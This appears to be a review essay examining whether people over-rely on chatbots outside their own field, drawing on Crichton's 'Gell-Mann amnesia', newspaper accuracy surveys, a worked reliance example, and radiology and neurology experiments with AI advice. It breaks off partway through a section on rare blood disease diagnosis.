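# Domain expertise and reliance on chatbots outside one's own field

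## The question, the terms and what would count as an answer

The novelist Michael Crichton (2002) used the term "Gell-Mann amnesia" for a habit he believed newspaper readers share. They find an article on a subject they know well full of mistakes, then turn the page and trust the same paper's report on a distant country. Writers on technology have since applied the term to chatbots such as ChatGPT. For example, a lawyer who catches a chatbot misstating the law may later trust its answer about a drug dose. Researchers can study whether people really behave this way and whether they are wrong to, but few have done so directly.

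A person's *home field* is a subject in which they have training or long practice. An *outside field* is any subject in which they have neither. For a radiologist, reading chest X-rays is part of the home field, and contract law is an outside field.

### An anecdote about newspapers

Crichton introduced the phrase in "Why Speculate?", a speech he gave in La Jolla, California, on 26 April 2002. His main complaint was about guesswork in the news, and he spent a few paragraphs on amnesia to explain why audiences keep believing a source that has proved unreliable. Crichton, whose own field was show business, had once discussed the matter with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. He cheerfully admitted that he borrowed the name because a famous one would make the idea, and himself, seem more important. The articles he had in mind were badly wrong, and he called the ones that reversed cause and effect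 "wet streets cause rain" stories. He thought that in ordinary life people soon discount someone who keeps lying to them, and that courts apply a similar maxim, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* (false in one thing, false in everything). He thought only amnesia could explain why people don't treat the media the same way.

He offered no data. Early in the speech he said, half joking, that he would argue by bald assertion, in keeping with the habits he was mocking. Nielsen's *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia* quotes a Wikipedia passage that calls the effect a "cognitive bias", which suggests that psychologists have measured it, but no published experiment appears to have tested it directly. It should be given only the weight of one clever man's observation about himself and his friends.

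The evidence for the chatbot version is of the same kind. Nielsen rewrites Crichton's passage with a new chat in place of the turned page. The user reads a bad answer with exasperation, then starts a fresh conversation and believes the next one. In an April 2025 essay, Breunig describes conversations with people who use ChatGPT, Claude and similar tools. They call AI incredible at nearly everything, but when Breunig asks what it does badly, they say it still gets things wrong in their own line of work. Lawyers, accountants, marketers and engineers all say this. They still use chatbots at work, but they review and revise the output.

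Forgetfulness is only one possible cause of that pattern. Experts may notice errors in their own field that they would miss elsewhere, as Crichton's story assumes. Or they may ask harder questions about their own field. A tax accountant might ask a chatbot about an obscure tax relief and then about how long to boil an egg, and the chatbot may well do worse on the tax question. In that case, it is reasonable for the accountant to trust its cooking advice more.

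The anecdote also runs together three claims, and a person can accept any one of them without the others. One is that experts detect errors in their home field. Another is that they over-rely outside it, accepting wrong answers of a sort they would have caught at home. The last is about *transfer*, a change in trust or reliance in one field caused by experience in another. Crichton's readers learn at home that the paper is unreliable, and the lesson stays there. Evidence of over-reliance outside the home field does not show that nothing transferred. Someone who has seen a chatbot botch the law may become warier of its medical answers and still accept most of the wrong ones, because wariness does not tell them which ones are wrong. (How far an error in law *ought* to lower trust in medicine is a further matter, since a source can be poor on one subject and good on another.)

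### Whether the premise holds

Crichton assumed that experts find press coverage of their subjects riddled with errors. *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, disputes this for non-political topics in leading papers such as the *New York Times*. The writer, who trained in geometry and works in biomedical research, has not had that experience. He found the paper's explainer on hyperbolic geometry excellent, and colleagues who study circadian rhythms, the body's daily cycles, raved about a long feature on their field. One scientist did complain in a talk about headlines that credited Neanderthal genes for early rising, when those variants explain only a small part of the differences between people. But the talk was titled "Are neanderthals keeping me up at night?", which gets the direction of the effect backwards, so the headlines were closer to the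 finding than the title was.

The post's author suspects that experts enjoy catching journalists out and treat small slips as proof of total ignorance. The research the author cites gives mixed support. A 2004 comparison found that most newspaper articles conveyed the results of scientific papers accurately. A 2012 study of coverage of 41 clinical trials found "spin" in 21, mostly of the same type as in the press release or the paper's own summary. In a 2015 study, scientists judging coverage reported inaccuracy rates of about 30 to 35% in most categories. The author concedes that the studies are not strong, that the search was not exhaustive, and that a close relation is a journalist. In the comments, an AI researcher replied that popular articles on AI misrepresent the work horribly. Another reader noted that circadian biology has attracted little popular writing compared with psychology,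 so its experts may have been lucky.

Surveys of newspaper accuracy have found more errors than the post might lead one to expect. Since 1936, American researchers have asked people mentioned in newspaper stories to mark the mistakes in them. Stray tabulates eight such surveys up to 2005, in which 41% to 61% of stories contained at least one mistake. In the largest survey, 48% of stories had a factual error, and 61% had an error of some kind, counting matters of judgement such as missing context.

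The nearest thing to a test of Gell-Mann amnesia comes from this line of work. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) compares that largest American survey, with replies on 3,287 stories, to a new one with replies on 504 stories from five Swiss papers. Respondents looked for errors and also rated the newspaper. The Swiss found factual errors in 60% of the stories but still rated their papers 5.5 out of 7 for credibility, and the Americans gave theirs 5.1. These respondents seem rather like Crichton's forgetful reader.

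Two further results weaken the comparison. First, most of the errors were small. On a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), factual errors averaged 2.8 in the American survey and 2.5 in the Swiss one, and respondents blamed a reporter's lack of understanding, which was Crichton's charge, in only about a quarter of the faulty stories. Second, people who found more errors thought less of the newspaper. The correlation between the number of errors and the credibility of the whole paper was −0.33 in the United States and −0.24 in Switzerland, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation with the credibility of the story itself was stronger, at −0.58 and −0.31. Errors in a story therefore seem to have lowered the credibility of the whole paper to some extent, which would not happen if the amnesia were complete.

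This is weak evidence, because people who already disliked a paper may have looked harder for its errors, and Porlezza and colleagues did not ask how far anyone trusted the paper on other subjects. Nieman Lab's *The corrections dilemma* (2023) reports an experiment that avoids the first problem. The News Co/Lab and researchers at Dartmouth College found that people who saw a news outlet's corrections understood the facts better and trusted its reporting less. This evidence is still indirect, because the outlet pointed out the error, whereas Crichton's reader finds it by knowing the subject.

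### Trust, reliance and the detection of errors

*Trust* is a user's belief or feeling that a system will perform well. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, or by letting people bet on the system. *Reliance* is accepting the system's answer, using it or acting on it. The two are often correlated, but a nurse may distrust a hospital's software and have to follow it anyway, and someone may trust a system mainly because it tends to agree with them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI when they should. So a survey in which physicians report low trust in chatbots does not show what they do with a chatbot's answer.

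*Over-reliance* means accepting wrong answers, and *under-reliance* means rejecting right ones. *Calibrated reliance*, which many researchers call appropriate reliance, means accepting answers when they are likely to be right and rejecting them when they are likely to be wrong.

*Error detection* is the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, which differs from general suspicion. A user who rejects half of all answers at random will reject half of the wrong ones, but also half of the right ones. To show that they can detect errors, a user must reject a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, makes a similar distinction. In UC Irvine's account of his study (2025), a "calibration gap" is the difference between what language models know and what people think they know, while a "discrimination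 gap" concerns how well people and models distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a user gives every answer a 90% chance of being right, the user has judged the chatbot's overall accuracy perfectly but has shown no ability to detect its errors.

Some researchers count over-reliance more strictly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term only for cases in which the user first decides correctly, then sees wrong advice and switches to it. The switch shows that the advice influenced the user. When the user's first decision already matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or merely agreed with it. However, the strict count makes fields hard to compare because it depends on how often the user is right at first. Suppose the AI gives ten wrong answers in each field, and the user alone would get 80% of those questions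 right in their home field and 30% in an outside field. The user then has about eight chances to abandon a correct answer at home, but only three outside. They could accept every wrong answer outside and still record fewer cases of strict over-reliance than at home. The broad definition avoids this problem, but it also counts wrong answers that did no harm because the user would have been wrong anyway.

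### A worked example with 100 answers

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions in a user's home field and 100 in an outside field, and gets 90 right in each. In the home field, the user accepts 95% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. In the outside field, the user accepts 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. When the user rejects an answer, they substitute their own, which is right 80% of the time in the home field and 30% of the time in the outside field.

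| | Home field | Outside field |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the user accepts (of 90) | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Right answers the user rejects | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| of which the user then gets right alone | 3.6 | 1.35 |
| Wrong answers the user accepts (of 10) | 3 | 8.5 |
| Wrong answers the user rejects | 7 | 1.5 |
| of which the user then gets right alone | 5.6 | 0.45 |
| **Correct in the end** | **94.7** | **87.3** |
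| Correct if the user accepts everything | 90 | 90 |
| Correct if the user works without the chatbot | 80 | 30 |

Compared with accepting every chatbot answer, using their own judgement gets the user 4.7 more correct answers in their own field and 2.7 fewer outside it. Outside their field, the user accepts nearly three times as many wrong answers as within it, but would still have done better by accepting more of the chatbot's answers.

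The answers that the user rejects explain this. In their own field, the user rejects 11.5 answers, of which 39% were right, and replaces them with answers that are right 80% of the time. Outside it, the user rejects only six answers, but 75% of those were right, and the replacements are right only 30% of the time. Even if the user detected errors as well outside their field as in it, they would finish with about 89 correct answers, still short of 90, because they would mostly replace the chatbot's errors with their own. A reference work would help more. If the user consulted one after each rejection and got the right answer 80% of the time, the total outside their field would rise to 90.3, even with the original, poor error detection.

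So greater reliance outside one's field is not by itself a mistake. A person who knows little about a subject usually has more to gain from a source that is mostly right, and should rely on it more than an expert would. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways of judging reliance. *Outcome-graded* reliance is judged by whether the AI turned out to be right in each decision. By that standard, the outside user in the example over-relied 8.5 times and the home user three times. *Strategy-graded* reliance is judged by whether deferring was a sound policy, given how often the user and the AI could each be expected to be right. On these numbers, deferring outside the home field was sound. Much of the worry about non-experts and chatbots is based on outcome grading, and some of it would not be justified under strategy grading.

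The arithmetic assumes, probably too generously, that users are equally accurate whether or not the chatbot was right. Questions that a chatbot gets wrong are often hard for people too. If the home user could answer only half of the questions the chatbot got wrong, with everything else unchanged, the home total would drop from 94.7 to 92.6. The example also treats every error as equally serious. A wrong dose can do more harm than a wrong date, and where one mistake could be ruinous, a person may be right to check the answer or refuse to act on it, even if accepting every answer would give the highest score. The example specifies the user's accuracy, but real users don't know theirs exactly, and experts may overestimate what they know outside their field.

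A study can also find a great deal of over-reliance without showing whether relying on the AI helps people overall. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could always decline to answer. The questions were difficult, and the AI's advice was wrong by design. With AI available, people almost stopped declining. They answered more questions, were correct about a third as often as people without AI, and were nearly twice as confident. Paying for accuracy and penalising errors made them more careful, though they still declined far less than people without AI. This is good evidence that a ready answer displaces "I don't know", a choice that the 100-answer example leaves out. But because the AI in these experiments was always wrong, a user who accepted all its advice would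 score zero, whereas the same user scores 90 in the example. To learn which policy serves people better, researchers have to include the AI's correct answers in roughly their usual proportion.

### What kind of study could answer the question

Many studies of expertise compare experts with novices on one task. A study might give physicians and members of the public the same medical questions and AI advice, and find that the physicians reject more of the wrong advice. That result helps show whether experts detect errors in their own field, but it is little evidence of what the physicians would do with legal questions. Laypeople are a poor proxy for physicians outside medicine, because physicians differ from the public in schooling, age, confidence and habits of checking, any of which could also affect how they judge advice on other subjects.

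Even comparisons of this sort are scarce. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured over-reliance, under-reliance or appropriate reliance by what people did. In 20 of them the participants were novices, and only two used people with experience of the subject or of AI. The research best suited to measuring calibrated reliance has therefore mostly studied people who were unfamiliar with the task.

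Following the same people across fields is stronger, because each person serves as their own comparison. If a physician accepts 30% of wrong medical answers and 85% of wrong legal ones, the physician's age and temperament cannot explain the gap. But errors in law might be harder for anyone to spot. A study can address this by also recruiting lawyers and giving both professions both sets of questions. If each profession does better in its own field, the difficulty of one subject cannot explain both results, and expertise becomes the likely reason.

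Even that design would not reveal transfer between fields. To test for it, researchers need to change what people experience in one field and measure the effect in another. They could randomly assign lawyers to see a chatbot make several legal errors or none, then give them all the same medical answers. If the lawyers who saw errors accept fewer medical answers than the other lawyers, their caution has transferred. If they reject more wrong medical answers but no more right ones, they have become better at spotting medical errors, though it is hard to see how a few legal errors would teach them to do that.

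In all of these designs, the AI must be equally accurate in both fields, or the comparison misleads. Consider a user who accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones in every field. Where the AI is right 90 times in 100, this user accepts 88.5 answers, three of them wrong. Where it is right 60 times in 100, the user accepts 69 answers, 12 of them wrong. The user's skill is the same in both fields, but an observer who counted only the accepted errors would think the user four times more gullible in the second field, and one who looked only at overall acceptance would think the user more cautious there.

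Accuracy can be equalised across fields with some effort. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on questions from various fields and kept four on which it was right about 75% of the time: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each field, the study then used a set of 48 two-choice questions, exactly 75% of which the model had answered correctly. Every participant saw one question from each field, and the model was wrong on one of the four. The averages for the four fields are therefore more comparable than most. But each participant saw a wrong answer in only one field, so the design cannot show whether the same person over-relies more in one field than in another. That would take several right and several wrong answers per person in each field. The wrong answers would also have to be about equally hard to spot,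 which is harder to arrange than equal accuracy because a lawyer may see at a glance an error that everyone else misses.

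## Radiologists and other physicians given computer advice on X-rays

The closest evidence from before ChatGPT comes from radiology. Emergency physicians and internists (doctors who practise internal medicine) often have to read chest X-rays themselves at night or at weekends, when no radiologist is on duty. They are highly trained, but the task belongs to another specialty. It is only partly outside their field, since they see many chest X-rays, but they have far less training in reading them than radiologists do. The computer advice in these studies comes either from an image classifier, a program that labels a picture with a term such as "pneumonia", or from researchers who present their own advice as a classifier's.

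### Wrong advice on chest X-rays

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 internal or emergency physicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each physician diagnosed eight patients online from a chest X-ray, a short clinical history and advice that gave findings and a diagnosis. The advice was right for six of the patients and wrong for two, chosen at random. Some physicians read that the advice came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the rest that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The instructions described both as performing at expert level. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, so only the label differed.

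The physicians rated each piece of advice from 1 to 7 on measures such as its usefulness and their trust in its source. Among those who thought the advice came from an AI, radiologists rated wrong advice a full point lower than right advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. Radiologists also rated advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a colleague, but the label had no detectable effect on their diagnoses.

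When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell by 40 percentage points among radiologists and by 38 among the other physicians. The scoring makes it look as if the specialists had hardly any advantage. A physician got a case right by accepting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice, so even someone who accepted 70% of all advice at random would show a 40-point fall, from 70% to 30%.

Gaube and colleagues also reported results for individual physicians, which allow a better comparison. Among radiologists, 28% rejected both pieces of wrong advice and 28% rejected neither, so the other 44% must have rejected one. On average, radiologists rejected about half of the wrong advice. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected both and 42% rejected neither, for an average of 38%. Adding the fall in accuracy to these averages gives each group's accuracy when the advice was right.

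| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 90% | 75% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50% | 62% |
| Cases scored as correct | 80% | 66% |
| Score from accepting all advice | 75% | 75% |

Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more likely to accept correct advice than incorrect advice. For the other physicians, the difference was only 13 points. They accepted more of the incorrect advice than radiologists did, but they also rejected a quarter of the correct advice, compared with a tenth for radiologists. Credulity could explain the first error but not the second. These physicians both over-relied and under-relied on the advice because they had trouble telling whether it was correct.

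The physicians would have scored nine points higher by accepting all the advice, as the outside user would have in the earlier example with 100 answers. The true shortfall is probably larger, because the scoring gave credit for rejecting a wrong diagnosis even if the physician's own alternative was also wrong. The physicians could not have known that the advice was right three times in four. No one diagnosed the patients without advice, so the experiment cannot show how many of the errors the physicians would have made anyway.

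Some of the cases involved known blind spots in reading chest X-rays, such as the tips of the lungs and the area behind the heart. On those cases, accuracy depended especially heavily on whether the advice was right or wrong. This suggests that training helps partly by teaching readers where abnormalities are easily missed, which they need to know to suspect a report that overlooks one.

The comparison between the groups warrants caution. The radiologists had more experience, averaging 7.2 years against 3.8 for the internists and 6.0 for the emergency physicians. The exercise took 10 to 15 minutes, and no patient's treatment depended on it. More importantly, nobody asked the radiologists to do an internist's work, so their advantage may have come from something other than knowing X-rays.

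### Right advice, with and without arrows

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used much the same materials with 106 radiologists and 117 internal or emergency physicians, but this time all of the advice was correct. They tested whether it helped to add arrows to the X-ray pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis.

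The arrows raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could have been due to chance. With arrows and advice labeled as coming from AI, the non-radiologists got 87% of cases right, nearly matching the 88% that radiologists got without arrows when they believed the advice came from a human colleague. This is encouraging for rural hospitals that have no radiologist at night.

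The evidence that non-specialists gained *more* than radiologists is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A statistically significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other do not show that the gains differ, and 5.7 and 3.4 are not far apart. The radiologists also had little room to improve because they were already close to the top of the scale. On the most difficult case, the arrows seem to have helped the radiologists considerably.

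Since the advice was always right, physicians were accurate whenever they agreed with it. An arrow might have raised their scores by helping them see a broken rib, or only by making the advice more persuasive. The study can show who benefits from good advice, but it could not test over-reliance. Gaube and colleagues suspect that their participants would have accepted wrong advice too, because the participants accepted right advice without arrows about as often as the physicians in the 2021 experiment had.

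Comparing the two experiments gives a small clue about how errors affect trust. Physicians in the 2021 study, who saw two wrong diagnoses among their eight, gave the AI's correct advice an average rating of 4.96. Physicians in the later study, who saw no errors, gave it 5.28. Ratings of correct advice from the supposed human were almost identical in the two studies, at 5.28 and 5.26. A couple of mistakes may therefore have lowered trust in the AI's other answers but not in a colleague's. The difference could have other causes, because the studies recruited different physicians, two years apart. Both studies also stayed within one subject, so they did not test whether a machine that misreads chest X-rays would lose credibility on, say, kidney disease.

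### Years of experience in one specialty

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes levels of skill more finely. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. They assigned each image to a category in BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

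The groups were small, with only five readers in the most experienced one, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the groups' average years of experience.

| Readers | Number | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
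|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, beginners did almost as well as people with 15 years' practice. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still misread most of the images. Dratsch said in the press release that he had expected the less experienced readers to be influenced and was surprised that the most experienced were too.

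If these rates held across all 40 mammograms, the beginners were correct on about 62% and the very experienced readers on about 71%. The system was right on 28 of the 40, so accepting every suggestion would have given 70%. On these estimates, even readers with 15 years in the specialty were barely more accurate overall than the system, though their own judgement changed which images they got wrong.

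The experiment had no readings without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 images may have been difficult to read even without AI, but a newer study makes it less likely that difficulty explains the whole effect. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study that compared assisted and unassisted reading on 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI missed a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that these misses cut readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, from 71% to 39%. Readers also spent less time looking at these cases. The AI's error seems to have affected how thoroughly they searched, before they weighed its advice against their own opinion.

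Experience may protect readers against false alarms from AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm on scans that had none, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of those scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without AI. Each group supplied just 30 ratings, so AI may still have some effect on very experienced readers, but the difference between the two groups is large.

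All of these readers were working in their own specialty. A radiologist with three years' experience is a beginner in that specialty and knows it. In the mammography experiment, the inexperienced readers were less confident in their own ratings, which may have made them more likely to accept the suggestions. A lawyer who asks about a drug dose, by contrast, is an experienced professional who is used to being right but knows less about the subject than any junior doctor. Confidence carried over from the law might lead the lawyer to reject more advice, including more good advice. Or the lawyer might feel unable to judge the advice and accept all of it. Differences between junior and senior radiologists cannot show which of these happens.

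The experimenters made 25% to 30% of the advice wrong to have errors to study, so their results also don't show that radiologists should do without such software. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish screening trial with more than 105,000 participants in which radiologists used a real system. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and correctly cleared the same proportion of healthy women.

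### When the software explains its answer

Chatbots usually explain their answers in fluent prose, and a study of X-rays offers some evidence of how such explanations affect readers who are not specialists. For *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students, mainly from Britain and Romania, who had some training in chest X-rays. None was a specialist radiologist, though a few were training to be. The researchers wanted people who knew enough not to depend on the AI completely but would still find it useful.

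Each participant looked at 80 X-rays. For each one, a real AI model suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia or fluid in the lungs, and the participant said whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The model was right 70% of the time. It gave no explanation for 20 images, a heat map for 20, a short written explanation in the style of a radiologist's report for 20, and both for the remaining 20. The heat map coloured the regions of the image that most influenced the model. The participants believed they were working with four different AI models, but the same classifier made all the suggestions.

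Participants liked written explanations best. They thought the model with heat maps was on average 17% less accurate than the model with written explanations, though the two were equally accurate. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants given text alone were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those given both text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those given a heat map alone. Text made participants more likely to accept suggestions, whether or not the suggestions were correct. They accepted 67.3% of suggestions that came with text and an average of 63.8% of the others. This helped them when the AI's suggestion was right but its explanation was poor.

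Three radiologists had scored how much of each explanation was factually correct. An explanation can be largely correct even when its conclusion is wrong, because it may describe shadows that are in the image and would be relevant if the patient had the suggested condition. These were the explanations that misled participants, who agreed with a wrong suggestion about 10% more often when it came with a comparatively accurate explanation than when it came with none. In one example, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave a highly rated explanation. A conscientious non-specialist might check the individual statements, but that would not have exposed the error.

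The combination of text and heat map worked better. When the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the suggestion, participants who saw both were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation. That difference remained statistically significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, though some of their other results did not. Across all the images, accuracy was about the same in the four conditions because the benefits and harms cancelled out. No specialists took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether radiologists would have resisted the text any better.

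### From image classifiers to chatbots

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 difficult cases with CT or MRI scans. Some worked alone, and the rest saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Those who saw the step-by-step argument were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone.

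The format also affected how often radiologists repeated GPT-4's errors. When its leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list of five gave the same wrong answer in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Those who saw the single diagnosis or the step-by-step argument did so in 25% to 31% of cases. This is odd, because doctors are taught to list alternatives to avoid settling on one idea too early. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 made its mistakes on somewhat different cases in each format. GPT-4 was also right more often in the step-by-step format (80% of the time, against 75% for the single diagnosis), which may account for part of that format's benefit.

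This seems to contradict the finding that text misleads people. One possible explanation is that an argument helps people who can judge its steps. Radiologists can check each claim against the scan and find the one that is wrong, while a medical student may notice only that the argument sounds like something a radiologist would say. If so, the same explanation could improve users' reliance in their own field and worsen it outside. No study here tested this, which would require giving specialists and non-specialists the same explanations. The tasks and models also differed, so the contrast may have nothing to do with expertise.

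Doctors may also notice an error in the advice and still follow it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents, doctors still in specialist training, on breast images with risk estimates from a language model. In 19% of the cases where the estimate was wrong but the resident chose the correct BI-RADS category, the resident still changed the plan for the patient to fit the estimate. A study that recorded only the category would have counted these residents as having resisted the advice.

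The X-ray studies found that trained people accept a great deal of wrong advice even in their home field, and that people with less training are worse at telling it from right advice. This is probably true of chatbots too, since nothing about the finding seems peculiar to images. The size of the effect may differ, because in every one of these experiments the evidence was on the screen, and a physician who doubted the advice could zoom in and look again. A person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often has only the answer. They could ask follow-up questions or look elsewhere, which the physicians could not do with CHEST-AI, but they would have to think of doing so. They also have to write the question, and a non-specialist may leave out the detail that matters most.

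An image classifier also covers only one subject. A radiologist who catches it overlooking a collapsed lung can't then ask it about contract law, so researchers can't observe whether the mistake affects the radiologist's trust in its answers in another field. To test for Gell-Mann amnesia, they need a system that the same person consults on many subjects, as doctors now do with ChatGPT.

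## Neurologists and other doctors consulting ChatGPT inside and outside their specialty

ChatGPT answers questions about any disease, so a specialist and a doctor from another specialty can consult it about the same patient. Several research groups have compared these two kinds of doctor. The participants all work in medicine, so even outside their specialty they have some relevant knowledge. A neurologist who treats epilepsy, for example, knows something about diseases of the nerves. But like the lawyer asking about a drug dose, that neurologist is an experienced professional rather than a beginner.

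### A hundred patients with damaged nerves

Polyneuropathy is damage to many nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. It causes numbness, pain or weakness. Its causes range from diabetes to rare blood disorders, and identifying the right one often takes a specialist. De Lorenzo, Moretti and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT in the diagnosis and management of complex polyneuropathies*, drew 100 cases at random from 409 patients at two referral centres in Milan. Doctors had confirmed each diagnosis over at least a year of follow-up, so the researchers had a reliable standard for judging answers.

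The researchers summarised each case in a fixed order: symptoms, examination, medical history, nerve tests, routine blood tests and family history. They left out the more specialised blood tests so that each summary matched what a neurologist would know after a first or second visit. In September 2024, they gave the summaries to ChatGPT-4o and asked for a leading diagnosis, two alternatives and one test that would settle the diagnosis.

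Thirty-six neurologists from ten countries answered the same questions about the same cases. Nineteen were specialists at polyneuropathy centres. The other 17 were general neurologists or had specialised in something else. After answering alone, the neurologists saw each case again with ChatGPT's response and could keep or change their diagnoses. They did not learn which diagnoses were correct.

| | Specialists | Non-specialists | ChatGPT-4o |
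|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct, working alone | 78.1% | 63.0% | 65.5% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, after seeing ChatGPT's answer | 78.7% | 65.4% | |
| Correct diagnosis among the three named, working alone | 90.2% | 77.5% | 82.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among the three named, after seeing ChatGPT's answer | 90.8% | 81.5% | |
| Appropriate confirmatory test, working alone | 70.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% |
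| Responses changed | 9.1% | 21.8% | |

(The paper's abstract gives the specialists' initial accuracy as 74.0%, not the 78.1% in its tables, and does not explain the difference.)

Non-specialists changed their responses 2.4 times as often as specialists, but they also had more errors to correct. At first, 37% of their leading diagnoses were wrong, compared with 22% of the specialists'. They would probably have changed more answers even if both groups had treated the advice the same way, so the higher rate doesn't show that they were more gullible. Their errors may explain much of the gap but probably not all of it, since they made only 1.7 times as many errors as the specialists.

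Non-specialists also had better reason to follow ChatGPT's advice. ChatGPT was slightly more accurate than they were, and about 13 percentage points less accurate than the specialists. Copying all its leading diagnoses would have made a specialist's score much worse but barely changed a non-specialist's. As general policies, the specialists' reluctance and the non-specialists' openness both look sensible.

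However, the non-specialists' own judgment added little to ChatGPT's. After seeing its answers, they were right 65.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as ChatGPT alone. For the three diagnoses taken together, they scored 81.5% and ChatGPT scored 82.0%. Someone who could tell which opinion was right whenever the two differed would have done better than either. How much better depends on how often the non-specialists and ChatGPT failed on the same patients, which can't be determined from the published averages.

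ChatGPT outperformed the non-specialists most in choosing the confirmatory test. In the second round, the neurologists could revise only their diagnoses, so it is unclear whether they would have followed ChatGPT's better advice about tests.

### Changes for better and for worse

To judge how wisely the non-specialists used ChatGPT, we need to know how many correct diagnoses they gave up. De Lorenzo and colleagues do not report this for either group, and confidentiality agreements keep the neurologists' individual answers from the public. In every 100 responses, the non-specialists changed 21.8 and made a net gain of 2.4 correct leading diagnoses, so they gave up between 0 and 9.7 correct ones. If they gave up none, 2.4 changes corrected a wrong leading diagnosis, and the rest altered the alternatives or replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. If every change either gained or lost a correct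 leading diagnosis, 12.1 gained one and 9.7 lost one.

The non-specialists may therefore have abandoned anywhere from none to 15% of their correct leading diagnoses. The specialists made between zero and about 4.3 harmful changes per 100 responses, which means they abandoned at most 5% of their correct diagnoses. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the study which group was better at distinguishing ChatGPT's good advice from its bad advice.

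It is also unclear how many of the changes ChatGPT caused. No comparison group reviewed the cases a second time without it, and some neurologists may have changed their minds on their own. On the other hand, everyone had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the advice, which De Lorenzo and colleagues think may help prevent over-reliance. A busy doctor who asks ChatGPT before forming an opinion could be easier to sway.

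The researchers classified 69 errors in ChatGPT's responses across two runs of the 100 cases. In 36% of the errors, ChatGPT had overlooked clinical information, and in 23% it had relied too heavily on laboratory results or past history. Only 7% were fabrications. In principle, a reader could spot the overlooked information in the case summary, but only if they knew it mattered. For example, ChatGPT sometimes missed POEMS syndrome, a rare condition in which a blood disorder damages the nerves and other organs. A specialist in a referral centre may recognise the pattern at once, but a general neurologist may seldom have seen it.

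Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o. Non-specialists would have even more reason to defer to a more accurate chatbot. Specialists' reluctance to defer was sensible here because they were more accurate than GPT-4o, but they could lose that advantage with a stronger model.

### Blood diseases and strokes

A smaller study from Chengdu, China, separates seniority from specialty more clearly. For *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) recruited seven physicians at each of four levels: doctors who had recently finished their residency, attending physicians from other specialties, attending haematologists and consultant haematologists. Attending physicians are fully qualified, so the second group is the closest to professionals working outside their own field. Each participant diagnosed five patients with rare blood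 diseases, first alone, then with a list of ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and finally with the model's reasoning as well.

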